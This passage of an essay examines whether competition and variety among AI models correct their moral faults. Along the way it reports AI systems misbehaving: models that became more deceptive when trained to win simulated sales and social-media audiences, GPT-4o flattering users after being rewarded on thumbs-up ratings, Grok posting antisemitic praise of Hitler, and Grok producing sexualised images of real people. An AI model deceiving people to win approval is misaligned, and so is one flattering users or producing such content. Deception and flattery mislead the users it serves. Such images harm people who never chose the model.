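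There were exceptions. Qwen made more false claims in sales even though training hardly helped it win, so the false claims can't simply have been what it took to win. On social media, Llama won more often while spreading less disinformation. This suggests that competition for an audience doesn't always reward lying, but El and Zou don't explain why this case differed.

The audiences were almost entirely simulated. In the one check with human participants, they preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent. That is close to the simulated result, but the check covered only one model and one task, and participants only said which pitch made them more likely to buy.

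The judges in this experiment saw only two messages. A simulated customer who read that a case was soft silicone had no product description to check the claim against. Collina and colleagues' doctor, by contrast, knows how each model behaves and what follows from its advice. Much of the difference between the two results may come from how much the judges know. Under the theorem, El and Zou's outcome would also count as a success for the company using the model, because its sales rise, and the harm to customers would not be counted.

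### Moral limits as a selling point

Firm moral limits give an AI model fewer ways to win, so it could lose to a model without them. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued along these lines in 2023. But such limits can also attract users, because a model that won't cheat, like a person who can't, is a safer partner. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, use a mathematical model to show when this would happen.

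In Ao and Wu's model, people meet in pairs, and each person's AI agent either cooperates or cheats. In their example, both people get 3 if both agents cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, its owner gets 5 and the other person gets nothing. Some people are selfish and care only about these payoffs. The others, called conditional cooperators, feel that mutual cooperation is worth an extra 3, so they would rather cooperate with a partner who cooperates (6) than cheat one (5). Nobody can see which kind of person they have met.

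Without any special technology, a conditional cooperator does better by cooperating than by cheating only if the partner is at least 50 per cent likely to cooperate too. If fewer than half the population are conditional cooperators, everybody cheats, including people who would have liked to cooperate.

Suppose people can choose a "moral AI", an agent that cannot cheat, and that everyone can see who is using one. A conditional cooperator who meets such an agent knows it will cooperate, and so cooperates too. Using one becomes worthwhile once more than a sixth of people are conditional cooperators. When the share is between a sixth and a half, moral AIs make cooperation possible where good intentions alone had failed. People choose an agent with moral limits here because their partners can see the limits, the agent cannot break them, and enough people will cooperate in return.

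The trouble is that selfish people can see the limits too. Suppose a third of people are conditional cooperators. By Ao and Wu's formula, 60 per cent of them adopt the moral AI, which is 20 per cent of the whole population. A selfish person then gets

0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8

on average. A moral AI's user gets 3 from each conditional cooperator and nothing from anyone else, for an average of 1. Conditional cooperators who kept an unrestricted agent average 1.4, so as a group they get 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.4 = 1.16. (These are material payoffs, without the extra value they place on cooperation.)

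Ao and Wu assume that the kind of person who does better materially gradually becomes more common. Under this assumption, the moral AI reduces the share of conditional cooperators, the people who had wanted it, to a sixth of the population. By then nobody wants the moral AI, and everybody cheats again.

They also examine limits that people cannot always see or that sometimes fail. If people can see a partner's AI only half the time, nobody wants the moral AI until a third of the population are conditional cooperators, but the erosion also stops when their share falls to a third. If the limits fail in 10 per cent of meetings, the threshold falls slightly, from 16.7 to 15.5 per cent, because partners still trust the moral AI while its user can occasionally cheat. The moral AI therefore attracts people for longer, and the erosion goes further.

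The most hopeful change is to let people refuse to deal with each other. Everyone, selfish people included, may then adopt the moral AI and turn away anyone without one. In that case they all get 3 and the erosion stops. But this is only one of several stable outcomes, and in others selfish people still do better than the rest. Real firms could aim for the first outcome by dealing only with agents whose limits they can verify. Ao and Wu mention an emerging standard under which agents publish a card with their provider, version and capabilities, but the card does not certify what an agent will refuse to do.

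This is theory without data, and the erosion depends on people's values following their material success. That shift in values may take decades, while developers release new AI models every few months. "Moral" here also means only that the agent can't cheat its partner, and the theory includes nobody else whom the partners might harm. Two slave traders with such agents would have dealt honestly with each other. Commerce may well reward AI models that honour agreements without making them better at detecting harm to people outside the deal.

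### QuitGPT

People sometimes change products because they object to how a company behaves. When OpenAI made a controversial deal with the Pentagon in early 2026, many ChatGPT users looked for alternatives in a movement known as QuitGPT. The effect appears in figures from Statcounter, an analytics firm that counts the visits each chatbot sends to other websites. TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at 'all-time low'* (2026) reports that Claude's share of these visits rose from 0.92 per cent in January to 2.91 per cent in March, more than doubling in a single month. It peaked at 3.6 per cent in one week of March and averaged 2.66 per cent in April.

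Much of the gain lasted at least a few weeks. Claude was 2.68 points above its January level in the peak week and still 1.74 points above it in April, about 65 per cent of the peak gain. Statcounter's chief executive, Aodhan Cullen, said some pullback was to be expected after a surge driven by news.

The shift was small compared with ChatGPT's share, which was still 76.85 per cent of visits in April. Even if all of Claude's lasting gain had come from ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost only about 2 per cent of its traffic. Some of the gain may have come from elsewhere, since people try a new assistant for many reasons, and publicity about a boycott also reaches people who don't share its aims. The measure is also indirect, because it misses people who talk to a chatbot without clicking a link.

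Gemini reached a record 9 per cent in the same month, and Cullen attributed its growth to Google building it into Android, Chrome, Search and its office software. Moral concerns can lead people to switch assistants, but so can building an assistant into products they already use, and Google can keep doing that after news coverage fades.

QuitGPT is also weak evidence that users select for better moral advice. The users who joined it objected to a military contract, which didn't change ChatGPT's answers about ageing parents or dying patients. A developer that wanted these users back would learn to be careful about military deals, but not whether its model gives too little weight to promises. Those who left also judged OpenAI by values they already held. They may have been right, but such a boycott can reward a company for matching its customers' values whether or not those values are sound.

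It does show that a moral objection can spread among users and change what they use within weeks. If researchers published strong evidence that one assistant's advice was leaving old people lonely, users could respond in a similar way. But that harm would be harder to convey than a deal with the Pentagon, and most of the first people to notice it would not be customers.

### What easier switching would change

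Leaving an assistant can mean losing the conversations it remembers, the instructions a user has written and its links to email and calendars. People whose employer pays for one assistant may not be free to leave it. Regulators could require developers to let users take their records to a rival, much as phone companies in many countries must let customers keep their numbers. A user could then try two assistants on the same family problem without having to explain the background again. Developers would also have more to fear from a movement like QuitGPT, since fewer people would stay only because leaving is a nuisance.

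Easier switching would not by itself change what people are looking for. Imagine a market with one frank assistant and one flattering one. Each month a share p of the frank assistant's users move to the flattering one, and a share q move the other way. The flattering assistant's share of users eventually settles at

p / (p + q).

If 3 per cent of other assistants' users switch to the flattering assistant each month, and 1 per cent of its own users leave, its share of users settles at 75 per cent. If a new law made switching easier and tripled both rates, its share would still settle at 75 per cent, but it would get halfway there in about five and a half months instead of seventeen.

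The market's final split will change only if the ratio of p to q changes. Published trials could change it if they persuaded some people that frank advice had served others better. If both flows were 2 per cent a month, the two assistants would end up with equal shares. Easier switching would then help, because people could act on the evidence sooner. It would also help if the present obstacles mainly hold back people who have thought hard about leaving, while those who just want a more agreeable assistant switch anyway. Nobody has shown that this is the case.

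Easy switching could also make developers more reluctant to let their models tell users something unwelcome. A doctor can give bad news partly because patients don't usually change doctors on the spot. Someone who has used an assistant for a year may similarly put up with one hard conversation because many earlier ones were useful.

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when customers are unhappy with an organisation, those who care most about quality are often the first to leave. The organisation then loses the people who would have complained most effectively. If the users who mind most about ChatGPT's moral advice all move to Claude, OpenAI will hear fewer well-argued objections to its model specification, while most of its users stay. A developer also learns less from departures than from complaints. OpenAI could see that people had left, but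 unless they said why, it could not tell whether they disliked ChatGPT's values, price or tone.

Switching models also does not help a mother whose son has followed a model's bad advice about her care, because she is not the customer. She can influence the market only through her son, through journalists and researchers who publish what happened, or through a buyer, such as a hospital or government, that asks how the model affects people like her before signing a contract.

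## How corrections are made, spread and sometimes come too late

Users who stay with an assistant can still complain about it, and developers sometimes respond within days. Developers corrected three well-known failures this way: Gemini's historical images in 2024, and GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's praise of Hitler in 2025. A fourth, Grok's sexualised pictures of real people, lasted much longer. If people could see these faults without looking at a rival's model, variety between models matters less for them than the argument for variety implies.

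### Gemini's historical images

In early February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini app that could create pictures of people. Users found that it put people of various ethnicities into historical scenes where they didn't belong, and often left out white people. The pictures went viral in the third week, and Google switched off images of people that Thursday, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

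Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when asked for football players, for example, but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff the results were "completely unacceptable" and promised better checks before launches. Google didn't begin to bring the feature back until late August, at first only for paying customers.

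Anyone who knew a little history could see this fault. Checking a rival's model might even have misled people, because Axios reported about a week later that Meta's image generator was making similar mistakes. Both companies were probably reacting to the earlier tendency of image generators to show a white man when asked for a chief executive. OpenAI had adjusted its DALL·E 2 in 2022 to show more varied people. When several developers adopt the same correction, they can all overcorrect.

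### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and ChatGPT began to praise almost any idea, including delusions and destructive plans. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that users, AI experts and former executives objected publicly. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

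OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the dates. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday its staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and ended the episode about five days after the release began.

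OpenAI had started to use people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the signals that reward a model in training. It thinks that this and several other changes together weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, the company tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and chose to rely on the users' reactions. The company had made the kind of comparison a careful reformer would want, but it still picked the worse version because it measured whether people liked the answers.

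ChatGPT's users could compare its answers with those they remembered from the week before. OpenAI's account doesn't mention any rival, but researchers at one had already described the general problem. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported that five leading assistants, including OpenAI's and their own, tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's model specification also discouraged this behavior. Yet about 18 months after the finding was published, OpenAI still did not test for flattery before releasing a model.

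After the failure, OpenAI added such tests and promised to hold back models that behave badly even if users like them. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Anthropic studied models from both companies and reported that all but one were sycophantic to some degree. Developers hadn't solved the problem, but this doesn't show that they had ignored the lesson, because some of the models dated from before the GPT-4o update.

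### Grok's extremist replies

xAI's chatbot Grok has an account on the social network X, where anybody can read its replies. Late on 7 July 2025, the company released an update that changed the account's hidden instructions. The next day Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. Its staff noticed on the morning of 8 July, and the company disabled the chatbot after the update had been live for 16 hours. It also thanked the X users who had reported the abuse, according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

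The staff looked for the cause by removing parts of the instructions and watching what changed, a very small-scale form of piecemeal engineering. They traced the behaviour to a few lines, including one that told Grok it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct and another that told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. When a thread already contained hateful posts, Grok added its own. Other developers could learn little from the repair because only Grok had these instructions.

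xAI called this an accident involving old code. But over the preceding holiday weekend it had openly told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as PolitiFact reported, and there had been earlier trouble. In February, users discovered that someone had altered Grok's answers so that it wouldn't name Elon Musk as a spreader of misinformation. In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when nobody had asked about it.

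The correction also didn't last. xAI removed permission to be politically incorrect from Grok 3's instructions, but similar wording appeared in Grok 4's, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. When asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web, found the jokes about "MechaHitler" and repeated the name. Willison (2025) recorded xAI's second repair on 15 July, an instruction that Grok's answers must not come from the stated beliefs of earlier Groks. A widely reported mistake can come back in the next model because the reports are still on the web.

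A slower change caused less alarm. The New York Times put the same questions to Grok under successive sets of instructions. By 11 July, its answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. People who share Musk's politics may regard the change as an improvement. Nobody could have seen it in a single reply, so the reporters had to compare several versions' answers to the same questions.

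### Pictures of people who never used Grok

In May 2025, researcher Kolina Koltai noticed that Grok would make sexually explicit images when people on X asked it to do things like "take off her clothes", Michigan Public (2026) reported. That summer, xAI added a "spicy mode" to its app. By January 2026, Grok had produced thousands of sexualised images of women and minors, according to Reuters' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026). Several countries blocked Grok or opened investigations, and California's attorney general opened one too, according to The Jakarta Post's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026).

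xAI first limited the feature in early January, Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported. On 14 January the company announced that nobody, including paying customers, could use Grok's account on X to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes. About eight months had passed since Koltai's warning. Reuters credits regulators with forcing the change. A ban of this kind can also spread a correction without any developer copying another, because the law applies to anyone who offers the same feature.

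### Where complaint works without a rival

People spotted nearly all of these faults without a second assistant. They judged Gemini's pictures by what they knew of history, ChatGPT's flattery by how it had answered the week before, and Grok's posts by standards of decency that almost everyone shares. One bad answer was usually enough to show the fault, and embarrassment gave the companies a strong reason to act. The women in Grok's pictures waited much longer. They could complain, but they could not put pressure on the company by cancelling a subscription, because they had none.

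These cases make complaints look more effective than they are, because failures become public only when somebody notices them. Advice that gave too little weight to promises would probably never make the news. Comparing models, as The New York Times did in its test of Grok, is a better way to find such faults. The Times compared versions of Grok, but if it had had no earlier version, it could have compared Grok with a rival's model.

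In the first three cases, the developer said the model hadn't behaved as intended. Google hadn't wanted inaccurate history, and OpenAI's written rules already opposed flattery. Neither company had to change its mind about a value, so these were mostly repairs to training or instructions. The change to Grok's pictures comes closer to a moral correction, because xAI had promoted adult content on purpose. It gave way only after governments stepped in.

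### Why each developer would rather copy

Finding a better disposition for an AI model costs money, and rivals can copy the result. Governments face the same problem when they try out new policies. In 1932 the American judge Louis Brandeis praised the freedom of a single state to serve as a "laboratory" for the rest of the country. Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, point out that each state would rather let its neighbours do the experimenting.

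The model has two districts. Each first chooses a policy, then decides whether to run an experiment at a cost of k. The experiment succeeds with probability p, and success makes the policy worth 1 more. After seeing both results, each district keeps its own policy or adopts the other's.

A district on its own should experiment whenever p is greater than k. Suppose that p is 0.5 and k is 0.3, so that it expects to gain 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Now give it a neighbour with identical needs that is already experimenting. The district's own experiment then makes a difference only if it succeeds and the neighbour's fails, which is worth

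p × (1 − p) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

That is less than the cost of 0.3, so the district does better to wait and copy. The table shows what each can expect.

| | Neighbour experiments | Neighbour waits |
|---|---|---|
| District experiments | 0.45 each | District 0.20, neighbour 0.50 |
| District waits | District 0.50, neighbour 0.20 | 0 each |

Together, the two would gain 0.90 if both experimented but only 0.70 if just one did. Even so, each would rather wait while the other experiments.

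The temptation shrinks when the districts differ, because a borrowed policy then fits less well. If the poor fit costs c, and each district has chosen the policy that suits it best, both will experiment when

c ≥ (k − p(1 − p)) / p² = 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2.

Callander and Harstad also find that districts that are fairly similar may deliberately choose policies that suit their neighbour badly, so that the neighbour has to run its own experiment. Both would be better off if their policies were closer together. If the districts are very similar, only one of them experiments.

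A central government can change this by announcing that it will later impose one policy on both districts. Forcing a district to adopt a policy that suits it badly is wasteful, but the prospect makes the districts compete, since each wants its own policy to be chosen. In the model, this makes districts more willing to experiment when the chance of success is below a half, and less willing when it is above a half. Andrews (2015) gives the example of Massachusetts, which reformed its health insurance before Congress adopted the main elements of the reform for the whole country.

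Callander and Harstad expect too few experiments when rivals are much alike, as AI assistants are. A developer may be less willing to pay for a large trial of its advice to families if its rivals can read the results. Written rules are even easier to copy. OpenAI and Anthropic have both waived copyright in their specifications, so a rival can copy a rule word for word, though it still has to train its own model to follow the rule. A developer might therefore make its improvements harder to copy, for instance by designing advice about ageing parents that works only with its own calendar and memory features.

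The comparison with states is imperfect. Residents in the model stay in their state, but AI users can switch developers, so a developer that improves its advice may win customers before anyone copies it, or lose them if they prefer flattery. A state's laws are also public, whereas a developer can keep the result of a trial secret, which protects its investment but leaves other developers' users with worse advice. Public failures are easier to learn from. OpenAI published the causes of the GPT-4o episode, so any other developer could use the findings without going through a similar failure.

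A regulator could set up a contest of the kind Callander and Harstad describe. It might announce that in three years every AI assistant in public hospitals will have to break bad news in whichever way did best in published trials. Developers would then have a reason to run the trials and to look for an approach that suits more people than their own customers. But after the three years all the hospitals would use the same approach, and nobody could compare it with another.

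### Whether lessons can spread too quickly

The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) that a group which shares its findings quickly can sometimes settle on the wrong answer. So when one developer publishes a result, it may be a mistake for the others to adopt it at once.

In Zollman's example, four medical researchers put the chance that a new treatment is better than the old one at 33, 49, 51 and 66 per cent. Only the last two think the new treatment is probably better, so only they try it. It is better, but both trials happen to come out slightly against it, which had a 16 per cent chance of happening. When all four hear both results, their estimates fall to about 18, 30, 32 and 46 per cent, so they all use the old treatment. They then get no more evidence about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. If the most hopeful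 researcher had known only her own result, her estimate would have fallen only to about 56 per cent, and she would have tried the new treatment again.

Zollman then simulated groups of different sizes, which took up to about 1,000 rounds of trials to settle. In one case, ten researchers compared a new treatment that works 50.1 per cent of the time with an old one that works 50 per cent of the time. The group settled on the better treatment in about 89 per cent of runs when everyone shared all their results, and in about 97 per cent when each researcher heard only from two neighbours, though this took far longer. With fewer connections, misleading early results reach fewer researchers, so somebody usually keeps testing the new treatment until better evidence arrives.

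The advantage of sharing less depends heavily on how hard the treatments are to tell apart. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulation with different numbers. With ten researchers who each treated 1,000 patients per round, sharing less raised the share of successful runs by under two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 per cent of the time. At 52.5 per cent it made no difference. Larger groups also had little to gain. With 100 researchers and a new treatment that worked 50.1 per cent of the time, as in the original simulation, limited sharing succeeded in every run and full sharing in 99.12 per cent, but limited sharing took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for full sharing.

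Zollman (2025) writes that the research has found no simple relationship between a network's shape and what its members come to believe. His original result therefore doesn't justify a general rule that developers should keep their findings to themselves. It applies best to small groups, small studies and nearly equal options.

Some moral questions about assistants fit that description, because there are few developers and the effect of a disposition may be small. But the family trial described earlier had about 10,000 families in each group, to distinguish 50 per cent of parents being lonely from 52 per cent. On Rosenstock and colleagues' figures, sharing less has almost no advantage for a difference of that size, even with only 1,000 cases per researcher. Developers that run trials this large should publish quickly, but studies with fifty participants are more likely to mislead everyone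 who acts on them.

Delay also harms people. With ten million families affected, a difference of two percentage points means up to 200,000 parents stay lonely while developers wait. That is too much harm to accept to guard against a small risk of agreeing too soon.

The greater danger is that developers copy conclusions without the evidence. Zollman's researchers share results and then draw their own conclusions, but a developer that trains its model on a rival's answers copies the rival's dispositions without seeing any results. Developers can also all react the same way to the same headline. Suppose every developer had made its assistant less warm after the GPT-4o episode. If a little extra warmth helps lonely people, nobody would find out, because no assistant would still offer it.

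Rosenstock and colleagues suggest better remedies than secrecy. Researchers could demand more evidence before dropping an option, or some could keep exploring one that looks unpromising. A public developer such as the Apertus team could keep exploring a disposition that commercial firms have given up, and a developer could keep an older version of its model running for a random group of willing users. Everyone could then keep sharing results without losing the alternative. Rosenstock and colleagues also cite work by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, who found that more sharing helped when some members of the group only wanted to win the others over. That finding matters for AI developers, who have products to sell.

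### Government rules on what models may value

Governments can make models more alike or more different. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It cites an unnamed model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures, an evident reference to Gemini. It tells federal agencies to buy only truth-seeking and ideologically neutral language models. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and to update their purchasing rules by March 2026.

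The order covers only what the government buys, and developers may sell other customers whatever they like. But it can be cheaper to train one model for everybody, so a large buyer's idea of neutrality may shape the models used by people who have no connection with the government. Ball and Hackemann count the administration's demands on diversity, equity and inclusion as political pressure on developers. Supporters of the order can reply that Google had already built its own values into Gemini without asking anyone. The order also lets developers show that they comply by disclosing system prompts, specifications and test results. If outsiders could see these disclosures too, critics of any persuasion could compare models more easily.

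The word "neutral" is the difficulty because its meaning can change. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma, but a later president could keep the same contract clause and substitute a different example. Several developers would then have to shift their models in the same new direction at once.

China's rules go much further. Since August 2023, they have required AI services offered to the public to uphold "socialist core values" and have forbidden content that threatens national unity or harms the country's image. Ball and Hackemann report that developers must prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are safe, in addition to the questions it must refuse. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, has built a "mainstream values corpus" for training models. Since November 2025, a recommended national standard has set out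 how developers should check training data and their models' answers.

Someone in China who asks five approved chatbots about Tiananmen Square learns little more than someone who asks one. A foreign model can reveal what is missing, as R1 1776 did, but people in China can't easily use foreign assistants. The different rules in China and the United States make the world's models more varied, but each country's rules make the models under them more alike, so only people with access to foreign models benefit from the variety.

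Ball and Hackemann propose a test for such rules. They consider it misuse to shape a model in ways that violate internationally recognised human rights, including access to information, or that serve a few powerful people at users' expense. A rule that hides the killings of 1989 clearly fails this test. The American order is harder to judge, since a government has to decide what it buys. A government could also use its purchases to encourage differences between models, for example by buying from at least two developers whose specifications disagree on contested questions.

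### Harm that no later version can undo

Popper's method works only when people can survive and reverse their mistakes. If a model helped someone spread a dangerous virus, the developer could repair the model but could not bring back the people who died. If the developer had released the model's weights openly, it also could not withdraw the faulty version.

Comparison also says little about rare disasters until one happens. Suppose five developers each run a model for ten years and none causes a catastrophe. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for a record with no events in it: the true rate could still be as high as about three divided by the number of trials. With 50 developer-years, that is

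3 / 50 = 6 per cent a year

for each developer, which hardly anybody would accept. Variety can even add to the danger, because one careless developer may be enough. If each of five independent developers has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 per cent.

Smaller harms can be permanent too. A woman whose altered picture has spread online can't have every copy deleted, and xAI's new restrictions didn't remove copies people had already saved. Society may learn from her case how to protect other women better, but that doesn't compensate her.

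### People who never chose a model

Mill wanted different experiments in living only so long as nobody injured others. Most effects of an assistant's advice on other people are an ordinary part of living together. A mother is affected if her son moves abroad for a job, but it would be absurd to ask her permission before he consulted ChatGPT about it. Using a stranger's photograph to make a sexual image is different, because the stranger bears all of the harm and gains nothing.

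X's second measure in January 2026 shows how easily a correction can overlook such people. The company said it would stop users from creating images of people in bikinis or underwear in places where doing so is illegal. A woman's protection would then depend on the law where the user is, even though she may live under a stricter one. Courts and regulators can give her a way to stop the harm without being a customer, which the market does not. Developers could also take complaints from people without accounts, who will often be the first to know about a problem.

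### Standards that change along with the advice

Slow changes are harder to judge because the views of the people judging them may change too. Suppose critics score how strongly an assistant puts careers before ageing parents, on a scale from 0 to 100, and notice an update only if it moves the score by at least five points. They would miss ten updates of three points each in the same direction, which together would shift the advice by 30 points. Users' views might also have shifted, particularly if the assistant fed their own opinions back to them, as the Lock-in Hypothesis describes. Comparing the assistant with a rival's model would reveal the shift only if the rival's model hadn't drifted in the same direction.

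People come to treat an assistant's habits as normal. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored the old one for paying customers within days. Some were defending a useful tool, while others missed the manner they had come to expect from a companion and would have judged any replacement by it.

Critics can guard against this by keeping some standards fixed. They can put the same questions to every new version, as the New York Times did with Grok, and keep old open-weight models for comparison. They could also include people who rarely use assistants among the judges. But a fixed standard can be mistaken. If someone had given the British public the same questionnaire every ten years from 1770, opposition to slavery would have looked like drift. Critics can use an archive to see that views have moved, but they then have to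 ask why. People have better grounds for a new view if they adopted it after hearing from those who suffered under the old one than if an assistant merely repeated it to them.

### A minimum for every model

Where trial and comparison can't be relied on to limit the damage, one proposal is to hold all models to the same minimum protections and let developers choose different values beyond that. Eli Lehrer (2025) would use existing law as the minimum in *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System*. General-purpose models could have different moral temperaments and express ideas that many people find offensive, as long as they didn't act illegally. If AI created a new danger, governments could pass a narrow rule against it.

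Lehrer would hold models that work as surgeons or engineers to a stricter standard, the code of their profession. These codes already conflict. For example, a doctor has a duty to admit a mistake to a patient, while the doctor's lawyer may have a duty to advise silence. Lehrer sees no need to reconcile the codes, and warns that if every system had to follow the same one, a single flaw could spread through billions of systems.

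But existing law can be wrong, and making it part of a minimum means that no model may depart from it. Under the American Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, a model bound by the law could not have helped anyone hide a person who had escaped from slavery. If every model had obeyed, comparing them would not have revealed the error. Existing law also includes China's content rules, so Lehrer's minimum would forbid some things in China that it permits in the United States.

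A much smaller minimum avoids most of this. It could prohibit only help with severe harm that nobody can undo or that falls on people with no say, such as making weapons of mass killing or sexual images of children. Society has nothing to learn from a rival model that provides such help. The minimum would not include a rule about how to break bad news, because differences between models are worth having there.

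The minimum can also restrict what models do without restricting what they argue. A model could refuse to help make a virus more infectious and still argue that the rule against helping is too strict. Lehrer makes a similar point about citizens, who must obey a law but may call it wrong. But arguments against the law would have done little for someone fleeing slavery in 1850, who needed a place to hide.

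A further defence of the minimum is that people can usually correct a mistaken refusal later, but not mistaken help with a weapon. This defence fails when someone dies because of the refusal, as might happen if a vaccine researcher couldn't get help during an epidemic. The minimum is therefore easiest to defend where few people need the forbidden help and those few have another way to get it. Licensed laboratories could use models without the usual limit, under supervision, and publish what everyone else loses because of it.

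Those laboratories would keep an alternative available, like researchers who go on testing a treatment that others have dropped. Lawmakers could also set each rule to expire unless its supporters make the case for it again, and let people harmed by the rule give evidence at the review. A determined person could still strip the protections out of a model they had downloaded. The minimum would mainly bind developers and the companies that run models for the public, whose services reach far more people.
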